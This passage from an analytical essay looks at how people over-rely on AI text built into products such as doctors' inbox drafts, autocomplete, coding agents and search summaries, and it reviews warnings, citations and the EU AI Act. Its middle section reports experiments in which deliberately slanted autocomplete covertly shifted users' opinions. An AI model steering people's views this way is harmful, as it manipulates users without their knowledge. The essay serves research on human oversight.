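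The replies printed in these papers are better evidence that some doctors thought about the content of the drafts. In one case, the AI had suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. In another, the AI had drafted an offer to prescribe a higher dose of a medicine, and the doctor instead asked the patient about the side effects. A Dutch doctor changed the recommended wait before sending in a stool sample after a norovirus infection from three weeks to four. The researchers picked these replies as illustrations, so we can't judge from them how typical such care is.

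Checking an AI draft properly may also take up the time the draft was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, comparing AI-generated replies with the real ones. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a more favorable result from New York University, where drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per response, though reviewing and editing could offset the gain.

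A busy doctor can therefore easily save time by ignoring the draft or by sending it after a glance, but only ignoring it is safe.

### Responsibility and the option to ignore a draft

The difference between the simulation and the clinics probably has several causes, and professional duty may be one. A doctor in a clinic is answering her own patient, signs the message and will hear about it if the advice goes wrong. At the hospital studied by Tai-Seale and colleagues, replies that began with a draft included a default line telling the patient that the named doctor had reviewed and edited the text. Knowing this might make a doctor more careful. But the software adds the line before she has read anything, so it doesn't show that she reviewed the draft.

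Doctors can also ignore drafts, which limits how many of the AI's mistakes reach patients. If doctors used 20% of faulty drafts, as the Stanford clinicians did with drafts in general, and missed two thirds of the errors in those, as in the simulation, about 13% of faulty drafts would reach patients with the error intact (0.20 × 0.67). With the Dutch hospital's 58% starting rate, about 39% would.

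These are rough figures from different groups of doctors. The true share should be lower if doctors reject bad drafts more often than good ones, which is one purpose of letting them choose. It could be higher if they mainly reject drafts for sounding robotic or being too long, since they would then keep fluent drafts with clinical mistakes. Clinicians in the live pilots complained about tone as well as accuracy.

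Low use is also an unreliable protection, because it may reflect the quality of the early drafts more than the doctors' caution. The Stanford, San Diego and Dutch pilots all used GPT-4 in 2023 or 2024. As drafts improve, doctors will have good reason to use more of them and will probably check them less, as people do with other reliable automation.

The simulation counted missed errors but involved no real patients, and the live studies didn't count how many errors were sent to patients. A hospital could count them by having independent doctors review a random sample of sent replies that began as AI drafts, along with a sample of replies written from scratch.

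Some evidence suggests that doctors also value the drafts for reasons other than speed or accuracy. The Stanford clinicians saved no time, but those who completed both surveys reported a lower mental workload afterwards, averaging 47 out of 100, down from 61. A draft may make it easier to start a reply, even when the doctor keeps little of it. It may also spare the doctor some of the thinking that would have exposed an error. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

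### Autocomplete that takes a side

Autocomplete, like a one-sided search summary, can sway people even when it contains no errors. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help, while the others used an editor in which GPT-3 continued their text in gray whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestions word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions made the model suggest text in favor of social media to one group and against it to another.

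Writers whose assistant gave slanted suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the suggested side in their sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had received suggestions favorable to social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. Attitudes shifted towards the suggested side by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, close to the quarter of a standard deviation that Xu and colleagues found for one-sided search summaries.

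Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. Those who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions, so people judged each suggestion to some extent. But few judged the suggestions as a set. Only 10% of people whose views matched the model's thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

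Haste explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the opinions people expressed by 0.38 points among those who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions also makes writing faster, so some people may have finished quickly because the assistant had influenced them.

Jakesch and colleagues compared writing with the assistant only to writing without it, so their participants might have changed their minds just as much after reading the same arguments in an article or a chat. Much of the same team addressed this question in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026).

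*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help, some received autocomplete suggestions in favor of testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Participants with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect.

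This is some of the best evidence that presentation changes how much AI text influences people, but autocomplete differed from the list in several ways. Its suggestions appeared while people were writing, responded to what they had just typed and could become part of their essays. People read the list beforehand and may have forgotten some of it by the time they wrote. A chatbot's reply would fall somewhere between the two, since it responds to the user but stays outside the document.

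The researchers think autocomplete is more persuasive partly because it leads people to put the AI's views into their own writing. However, about 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted no suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. They may have restated the suggested points in their own words, or reading the suggestions may have been enough. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

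*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes an explanation that would cover both groups. Suggestions draw a writer's attention while she is deciding what to argue, so she reacts to the AI's idea instead of developing her own. Because she can refuse any suggestion, she still feels in control and accepts suggestions more readily. She then adapts the text to her own tone and experience, and comes to see it as her own view. The work is described in the paper as "not strictly causal". It also studied assistants that push an opinion, so the account may fit ordinary predictive text less well.

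If this explanation is right, being able to ignore a suggestion protects doctors more than it protects writers. A doctor who discards a draft and writes her own reply keeps the AI's mistakes from reaching the patient, although the draft may still have influenced her thinking. When an AI suggests arguments about the death penalty, the harm is their influence on the writer's own views, which can happen even if she rejects every suggestion, because she has already read them.

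The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured attitudes weeks before the writing task and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not change. Some participants received a warning about the bias before writing, and others learned about it straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

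About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. They could have said this even if they were paying attention, because each suggestion may well have been reasonable, and a person who sees a few sentences from one side can't easily tell what the assistant would have suggested to someone else. The experiments used models that the researchers had deliberately slanted and measured attitudes shortly after the task, so they don't establish that ordinary autocomplete changes people's politics or that the changes last.

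### Code that people can test

Programmers, unlike doctors and essay writers, can check a suggestion by running it. A test may reveal that a suggested function crashes or returns the wrong answer, even if nobody has read the code closely. But a program can give correct results and still be insecure. For example, a user who types a name into a search box and gets the right record wouldn't notice that an attacker could use the same box to delete the database.

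In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text. Those with an AI assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code overall than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Within the AI group, people who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

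Codex is now several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is today. The mismatch between people's confidence and their code's security is more likely to have lasted, since it depends on what people can see when they run a program. Participants had to type requests to the assistant, so it was closer to a chatbot than to autocomplete.

Experienced programmers working on their own projects can be much more demanding. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 of them in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by the research organization METR. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. Three quarters reported reading every line of AI-written code, and more than half reported often making major changes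 to it.

The developers also took 19% longer with AI than without it, although they believed it had made them faster. Similarly, the doctors' editing used up the time that the drafts should have saved. The developers knew their projects well and would have to maintain the code, so they had both the ability and a strong reason to check it. However, their rejection rate doesn't measure how many mistakes remained in the code they kept.

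Coding tools have changed a great deal since early 2025. An agent can now work for hours, edit many files and run commands, and reading every line may take more time than anyone is willing to spend. Many agents instead ask for permission before certain steps, such as deleting a file or installing a package.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. The company linked the figure to "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Fatigue is plausible because people quickly stop checking automation that usually works. But the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it, since most requests may deserve approval.

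Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful and 50 are harmless but unwanted. A perfectly attentive user refuses those 70 and approves the other 930. Another user refuses 70 at random without reading any. Both approve 93% of requests, but the first approves none of the harmful ones and the second approves about 19 of the 20.

To tell these users apart, a developer would need to know which requests deserved refusal. The developer could plant a few harmless requests that look risky and count how many people approve them. Another option is to check whether users refuse dangerous commands more often than routine ones, or take longer to decide on them. A user who approves a request to delete a folder as quickly as a request to list its contents is probably not reading either.

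In its report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

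That may be a better use of attention than clicking through hundreds of prompts. It works less well for steps that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, because noticing even a minute later is too late. More interruptions could also reflect harder tasks instead of closer supervision, and Anthropic's figures don't measure how many harmful actions people caught.

### The missing comparison with chat

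None of these studies compared the same AI help in a chat window and inside work software. Tai-Seale and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues, and the two coding experiments compared AI help with no AI help. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones. Biro and colleagues gave every doctor the same drafts. These studies are good evidence that people overrely on AI in work software, but they don't show whether the same people would have caught more errors in a chat window.

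Williams-Ceci and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of embedding, because they compared AI suggestions that appeared as people wrote with a fixed list that people read beforehand, and both argued the same side. Their results suggest that AI text can influence people more when it appears inside their own writing. But the study measured changes in opinion, and nobody has shown that the same difference applies to catching factual mistakes.

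One trial hints that doctors may rely on AI too little when they have to consult it themselves. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed good answers, or asked the model worse questions than the researchers did. The contrast with the doctors who accepted faulty drafts in their inboxes may have nothing to do with the setting, because diagnosing a difficult case is a very different task from answering a routine message.

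Coding agents make it harder to compare chat assistants with embedded tools. Claude Code works like a chat assistant, but it also changes files in the programmer's own project, and both facts may affect whether she approves a command.

The experiment would be simpler to run in the inbox. Researchers could take the 18 drafts from Biro and colleagues' simulation and show half of the doctors each draft already in place under the patient's message. The other half would paste the message into a chat window, receive the same draft and copy it back. If the second group caught more than a third of the errors, the extra steps would seem to make doctors more careful. But that group might also catch fewer, since doctors who have made the effort to ask for a reply may be more inclined to use it.

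## Do citations, AI labels and warnings make people check more?

Companies usually try to make people more careful with AI text by linking it to sources, labeling it as AI or warning that it may be wrong. Some researchers have also made people think before seeing the AI's answer. Any of these measures might lead people to check more or to judge better which answers are right, or it might only change how much they trust everything the AI writes. In experiments, citations have mostly raised trust, and a general warning has done very little. Making people think first reduces overreliance, but they dislike it.

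### Citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to type ten questions each into a simple website and rate their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some participants' citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others saw random citations taken from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon could cite a page about sales software.

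People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did.

The evidence on random citations is weaker than the abstract suggests. The main text directly compares answers with random citations to uncited answers only for citations that participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for uncited answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, as Li and Aral's main analysis did, so its result is less certain than it looks.

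Each citation appeared as a number that revealed a web address when participants moved the mouse over it, which Ding and colleagues counted as checking. Participants checked 9.8% of the answers with citations, and 83 of the 197 people who had citations (42%) checked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to check each of the ten answers, about 64% would have checked at least once (1 − 0.902¹⁰). As with chat users in general, some people checked repeatedly and most never did. People shown five citations checked more often, but it is also easier to move the mouse over a row of five numbers by accident.

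Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the others, but they chose which ones to check, so this doesn't show that checking reduced trust. Suppose one answer in ten looks doubtful and gets a trust rating of 6, and the rest get an 8. If people check half of the doubtful answers and 5% of the others, they will check 9.5% of all answers, which is close to the real figure. The checked answers will average about 6.9 and the unchecked ones 7.9, even if nobody changes their rating after checking. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of doubt, though their abstract describes a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations."

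The study's data could show how checking citations affects trust. Valid and random citations looked the same until someone hovered over them, so the people who checked each kind should have been equally doubtful beforehand. If those who found an irrelevant address trusted the answer less than those who found a relevant one, the address must have caused the difference. The main text doesn't report this comparison. But people trusted answers with random citations less overall, which suggests that some did learn from the addresses, since nothing else on the page distinguished random citations from valid ones.

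These results don't measure whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because nobody scored the answers for accuracy. Li and Aral likewise found that source links raised trust, with no clear difference between valid links and broken or irrelevant ones. For readers who don't open sources, a citation mainly provides reassurance.

Search summaries give readers little help in telling strong sources from weak ones. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a safety assessment based on test accounts for children, examined more than 2,100 citations in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It classed 30% as high-quality sources, such as government agencies and peer-reviewed research. Another 29% came from platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and had the same formatting. The assessment recommends making the types of source look different, which would let readers discount a forum post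 without opening it.

### Where the sources appear

The layout of sources affects how people look at them. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 Americans write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four layouts and recorded what they did with the sources:

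| Layout | Where source details appeared | Reading sessions per person | Total reading time | Times the mouse passed over a source card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the reply | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.5 |
| Hover card | In a preview when the user pointed at a citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 6.2 |
| Footer | Below the reply | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 26.0 |
| Sidebar | Beside the sentence that cited them | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 33.1 |

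People opened the most sources when the details were hidden, and moved the mouse over the most sources when the details were in a sidebar. Both results are partly due to the layouts, since people who can read a preview have less need to open the page, and people often move the mouse across a sidebar to reach something else. Even with the collapsible list, people had only about one reading session for every six citations the chatbot showed them.

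The participants also had unusually strong reasons to look at the sources. Each watched a video on how to use them, and had to cite at least four and send the chatbot at least four messages. About 61% stopped after the fourth message. People who do the minimum in a paid study about sources will probably do less when they only want an answer.

The layouts had no significant effect on trust. To measure judgment, He and Liu had GPT-5.1 score the essays on skills such as combining several sources and weighing evidence. The sidebar's effect on these scores depended on how many citations the chatbot gave. In the paper's statistical model, sidebar users start with an overall score 0.36 points below that of people with the collapsible list, but the gap shrinks by 0.02 points with each citation, so they score higher after about 18 citations. Participants saw 26 on average over the whole conversation,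 which suggests that the sidebar helped a typical user slightly.

He and Liu suggest that a sidebar saves people from remembering where each claim came from. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign the number of citations. Someone who asked more questions would have seen more citations, and the sidebar may have suited persistent people. The experiment also had no planted errors, so a better essay doesn't mean its writer was better at spotting false claims.

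The same kind of calculation implies that people also found the sidebar less useful than the list until they had seen about 35 citations (1.41 ÷ 0.04), more than most of them saw. He and Liu nevertheless conclude that designers have "a safe zone to add friction", because trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between layouts. The estimates are too imprecise to show that they were equal across layouts. None of the layouts made anyone wait for an answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger kinds of friction.

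Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reports that Google's AI answers will show more links beside the passages they support, and that desktop users will get previews of the linked pages. The previews resemble the hover card, whose users opened the fewest sources. If Google's users also open fewer, the previews may have told them enough, or they may have taken a relevant-looking title as proof.

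### Labels and warnings

In October 2023, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer on 508 people in Germany (*AI talking science*). Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and read a conversation about it between a user and a chatbot. Half of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be poor.

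The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = 0.11) or how credible they found its information (p = 0.15). It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. People's existing attitudes to chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did. The experiment could reliably detect a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one.

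One possible reason is that people didn't take in the disclaimer. When the researchers asked whether they had been told about the chatbot's data sources, 55% of participants answered wrongly. But the effect still wasn't significant when these people were excluded. Greussing and colleagues also suggest that the disclaimer was too generic, and propose testing warnings about specific pieces of information. The car-shopping experiment supports that idea, since red marks on uncertain figures doubled accuracy on the difficult task. A general warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which one to check.

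All the information about sunscreen was correct, so lower ratings would not have shown better discernment. The experiment also didn't measure whether people looked anything up.

Naming the AI as the source had a larger effect, and it can lower trust even when the text is accurate. In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, Greussing and colleagues attributed the same information to either a chatbot or a human scientist. On seven-point scales, the chatbot scored 5.11 for trustworthiness and the scientist 5.64. The information scored 4.96 for credibility when attributed to the chatbot and 5.38 when attributed to the scientist. The paper also cites a study in which people rated arguments about vaccination as lower in quality when they were labeled AI-generated than when they had no label.

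Google normally puts the label "AI Overview" above its summaries. In October 2026, the label was missing from some overviews about films and television shows on desktop computers, but it appeared on the same overviews on phones. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, suspected a bug, which was the cause when labels went missing before. If it was a bug, Google could use the data as an accidental experiment and compare how often desktop users opened other pages with and without the label.

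Google's warnings are harder to find than its labels. On a help page titled *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to check important information in more than one place. But someone reading a search summary has little reason to open that page.

In its health overviews, Google advised readers to consult a professional and warned that AI responses may include mistakes. Gregory reported in February 2026 that this warning appeared only after a reader clicked "Show more", below all the additional medical advice and in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this, but replied that overviews often recommend medical attention in the summary itself when appropriate. In the earlier audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy, 11% of overviews did so.

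A patient who is satisfied after reading that she needs a blood test every two weeks would therefore never see the warning. Only people who want to read more would see it, and they may already be more careful. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan told Gregory that the disclaimer should come first and be the same size as the rest of the text. More people would then see it, but the German experiment gives little reason to expect a general warning to change what they believe.

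Google has changed these notices several times. An earlier version of its AI search carried the notice "Generative AI is experimental", according to Microsoft's design example *Google Search*. Microsoft says such notices may help but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and it advises companies to test them with real users. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Tests Check Important Info Disclaimer* (2025) describes Google's test of another notice, "Check important info." In tests in the summer of 2026, Common Sense Media generally saw "AI can make mistakes", but not on every answer.

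In August 2026, Schwartz reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that Google had begun to open some overviews to full length automatically. Readers may no longer have to click to see the warning in those overviews. But the expansion also pushes the ordinary results further down the page, and they are the easiest thing to check a summary against.

### Making people think first

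A stronger approach is to delay the AI's answer until people have thought for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to ask for it. The researchers compared these "cognitive forcing" designs with showing the suggestion immediately, along with an explanation or a note about the AI's confidence.

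Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing designs than with the designs that showed suggestions immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than those who don't, though the people who don't presumably need the help more.

Deciding first probably works because it gives people something to compare with the AI's answer. A doctor who has written down a diagnosis will notice when the AI's draft assumes a different one. Deciding first should help much less when the reader has no idea what the answer is. If a search page made the patient guess how often to have her blood tested, she might type "every month", see "every two weeks" and feel reassured that the AI was more cautious than her guess.

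The coaching chatbot tested by Bink and colleagues and the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulator got people to think about checking in general, without forcing them to think about the answer itself. Neither clearly reduced mistakes, and both left people free to accept the answer without forming their own view.

All of this conflicts with the reason people use search summaries and suggested replies, which is to save time. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London told Gregory that AI Overviews are "designed for speed, not accuracy". A pause delays every answer but helps only with the wrong ones, so its value depends on how common and how serious the errors are. The waiting time for each extra error caught is:

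(length of the pause) ÷ (error rate × extra share of errors caught)

Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-second pause leads people to catch an extra 20% of errors. If 9% of answers are wrong, readers wait about nine minutes in total for each extra error caught (10 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 556 seconds). If 1% are wrong, they wait about 83 minutes. Few people would accept either wait to avoid a wrong film date, but both are worthwhile if the error is a dangerous interval between blood tests.

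A company could therefore limit pauses to subjects where mistakes do serious harm, or to answers with low confidence scores. Google can evidently recognize many health searches, since it adds a special warning to them. But even a worthwhile pause will lower satisfaction ratings, because readers notice every delay and seldom learn which mistake it prevented. A company that chooses designs by those ratings will tend to remove the effective ones.

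Readers who want to slow themselves down can't turn off Google's AI Overviews, but after each search they can select a "Web" filter to see only links, according to Google's help page. This is most useful to people who already distrust the summaries.

The simplest way to make people consult other sources is to show no summary. Gregory reports that Google has removed AI Overviews for some medical searches. A patient who gets only links has to open a page or at least compare a few snippets, and no false summary can mislead her. But she also loses correct summaries, and she may do no better with the links. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the people with ordinary results still got the answer wrong.

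## Do safeguards designed for chat still work in embedded products?

Citations, labels, warnings and pauses all leave the last check to the reader. A developer that releases an AI product with a notice to check its answers relies on users to catch the mistakes its tests missed. A regulator does the same when it allows a system on condition that a person reviews the output. Both assume that the user knows AI wrote the text, sees the warning, reads the whole output, can question it, and is able and motivated to catch errors. Embedding makes several of these assumptions less likely to hold, but some of these safeguards protect people very little even in chat.

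### What the user has to do

Chat users know they are reading AI text, but embedded text may have only a small label or none. Knowing that a text is AI-generated seems to have a modest effect on how much people believe or share it, but neither Li and Aral nor Greussing and colleagues set out to test whether it helps people catch mistakes. This knowledge may matter more when AI text arrives under a trusted person's name. A patient whose doctor sends her a lightly edited AI draft will probably assume the doctor chose the two-week interval for her blood tests, so she has little reason to check it.

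Embedded products can also hide the warning, as Google did by putting it behind "Show more" in its health overviews. Hiding it probably matters less than it seems, because general warnings have had weak effects even on people who noticed them.

Whether people read the whole output may depend more on its length than on the setting. Readers are more likely to finish a search summary than a long chat answer because summaries are usually short. But Google shows only the start of some overviews until the reader expands them, and the sentence about the medicine becoming toxic could be in the hidden part. A coding agent can change more files than anyone will read. There is little evidence on whether people read the whole output. Tai-Seale and colleagues, for example, measured how long doctors read before replying, but not which parts of a draft they read.

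Chat has a clearer advantage in letting people question an answer. But the car-shopping experiments suggest that people seldom do so unless something, such as a figure marked in red, gives them a reason to doubt it. Losing the chance to ask may therefore make little difference, and a search reader who doubts the answer can look at the other results on the page.

The ability and motivation to check AI text depend mostly on who the user is. Work software often shows it to experts who are responsible for the result. The doctors in the simulated inbox missed two thirds of the planted errors, even though such experts should be a stronger safeguard than laypeople using a chatbot. Rewards for accuracy reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but someone who searches for a clinic's phone number has little reason to examine the summary above it.

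Ability and motivation matter most of the five, because knowing the source and reading every word don't protect a user who can't spot the mistake.

### Errors that get through

How well users protect a product depends on how often they check and how many errors they catch when they do:

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked × share of errors caught when checked)

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, using invented numbers:

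| Error rate | Share checked | Errors caught when checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One half | 80% | 60 |
| 10% | One fifth | 80% | 84 |
| 5% | One fifth | 80% | 42 |
| 5% | None | None | 50 |

In the first row, users check outputs containing 50 of the 100 errors and catch 40 of them, so 60 get through. If they check only a fifth of the outputs, they catch 16 and 84 get through, which is 40% more. A more accurate product can make up for this. With a fifth of outputs checked, fewer than 60 errors get through if the error rate is below about 7.1% (60 ÷ 840). Below 6%, fewer than 60 get through even if nobody checks anything.

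Greater accuracy can make up for the loss of user checking more easily when users were catching few errors. If users catch a share *s* of all errors, losing their checks multiplies the errors that get through by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). For users who catch 40% of errors, that is a factor of about 1.7, so halving the error rate would more than compensate. For expert reviewers who catch 90%, it is a factor of 10, so the error rate would have to fall by 90% to compensate.

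The number of errors that get through also depends on the number of outputs, and embedded products often produce text that nobody requested. If the product in the third row showed people 2,000 outputs instead of 1,000, it would let 84 errors through, as many as the less accurate product in the second row.

Real users may catch far fewer than 80% of the errors they check. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants opened an outside page for about 62% of the chatbot's answers, but they were right only about 25% of the time when the chatbot was wrong. Even if every correct answer in those cases came from checking, participants would have corrected only about 40% of the errors they checked (0.25 ÷ 0.62). At that rate, users miss 75 of every 100 errors, compared with about 67 in the simulated inbox. The tasks differed too much to show which setting is safer, but users in both did worse than in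 the first row of the table.

The formula gives a wrong film date the same weight as a dangerous interval between blood tests. It also assumes that people check right and wrong answers equally often, which was roughly true in *The Decision to Verify* but may not be elsewhere. It leaves out correct answers that people reject after a misleading check.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, addresses the risk that human reviewers will rely too much on machines. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

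These requirements don't apply yet because amendments in July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the law lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

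An ordinary search summary probably isn't high-risk. That category covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, as well as listed uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 would also fit a search page badly, because it depends on people whom an organization assigns to oversee the system, and a patient using Google has no such role.

Office assistants are harder to classify. DLA Piper (2026) notes that organizations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the answer depends on how the provider presents the product. An assistant offered for a wide range of tasks counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service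 isn't enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. An assistant advertised for ranking job applicants would therefore probably fall under Article 14.

A company also can't avoid the high-risk category by having an employee approve each decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them as less risky. The draft is not binding, and the Commission may change it.

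Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law, by focusing on AI providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also examine how hard an awareness requirement would be to enforce. Skitka's flight simulator study gives their concern some support, since teaching students about automation errors reduced only one of the two kinds. Changing the interface may help more, as it did in the hardest mazes. Article 14 leaves room for this, since it calls for suitable interface tools and for oversight measures that fit the context of use.

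### The duty to tell people about AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

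The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avoiding overreliance as one purpose of telling people that AI is involved. But the duty does not require telling them that the AI's answer could be wrong.

The table shows how the rules seem to apply to embedded products. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

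| Product | Human oversight under Article 14 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Machine-readable marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary on a search page | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Chat assistant in office software | If its intended uses include high-risk ones | Yes, unless obvious to trained staff | Usually |
| Text autocomplete | Only as part of a high-risk system | No | Not for single words or standard editing |
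| Code completion | Only as part of a high-risk system | No | No |
| AI-drafted reply that a doctor sends | Only if the tool is high-risk | Not to the patient, if the doctor properly reviewed it | Probably |

It is uncertain whether the duty to inform covers search summaries, because the Commission's guidelines don't include one among their examples. The Commission excludes AI search that finds information without generating or changing content, but an AI Overview generates content. The Commission also counts a single prompt followed by a single reply as an interaction, and a search that produces a summary fits that description.

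Google's "AI Overview" label would probably satisfy the duty. The European Commission doesn't accept a notice that people can easily miss, such as one hidden under several menus. That standard covers only the notice about AI, so Google could apparently keep its separate warning about mistakes behind "Show more". Health searches may require more, because the guidelines describe reminders and disclosures suited to the context as "likely to be necessary" where people face a greater risk of being misled, and give health advice as an example.

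Machine-readable marks don't help someone reading a summary, because only software can detect them. Article 50 requires a visible label on some published text about matters of public interest, including public health. The Commission exempts a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. An overview written for one search seems similar, but if Google stored it and showed it to everyone who typed the same words, it would seem more like published text.

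In work software, the exceptions cover many people who still miss errors. The Commission considers the use of AI obvious in coding chatbots available only to professional developers, internal assistants for trained staff, and diagnostic tools for trained health professionals. This is reasonable for a rule about awareness, since these users already know they are using AI. But in the trial described by Sánchez, physicians trained in AI literacy followed a language model's wrong advice. Autocomplete is also outside the duty, but a simple AI notice would probably do little there, since telling people about its bias didn't protect them in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues.

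The rule on messages is more worrying because it lets human review replace disclosure. A patient doesn't need to be told that AI drafted her doctor's reply if the doctor properly reviewed and sent it. A doctor who only glanced at the draft hasn't met that condition, but neither the patient nor a regulator could easily tell. The Commission sets a more explicit standard for published text, where a review must at least include fact-checking and a superficial look doesn't count. Applying that standard to every routine message could take up the time the draft was meant to save.

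National authorities will do most of the enforcement, while the EU's AI Office can act on AI built into the largest search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### When human review makes a flawed system look safe

Relying on human review can do harm if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. The policy scholar Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, legitimize flawed systems without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

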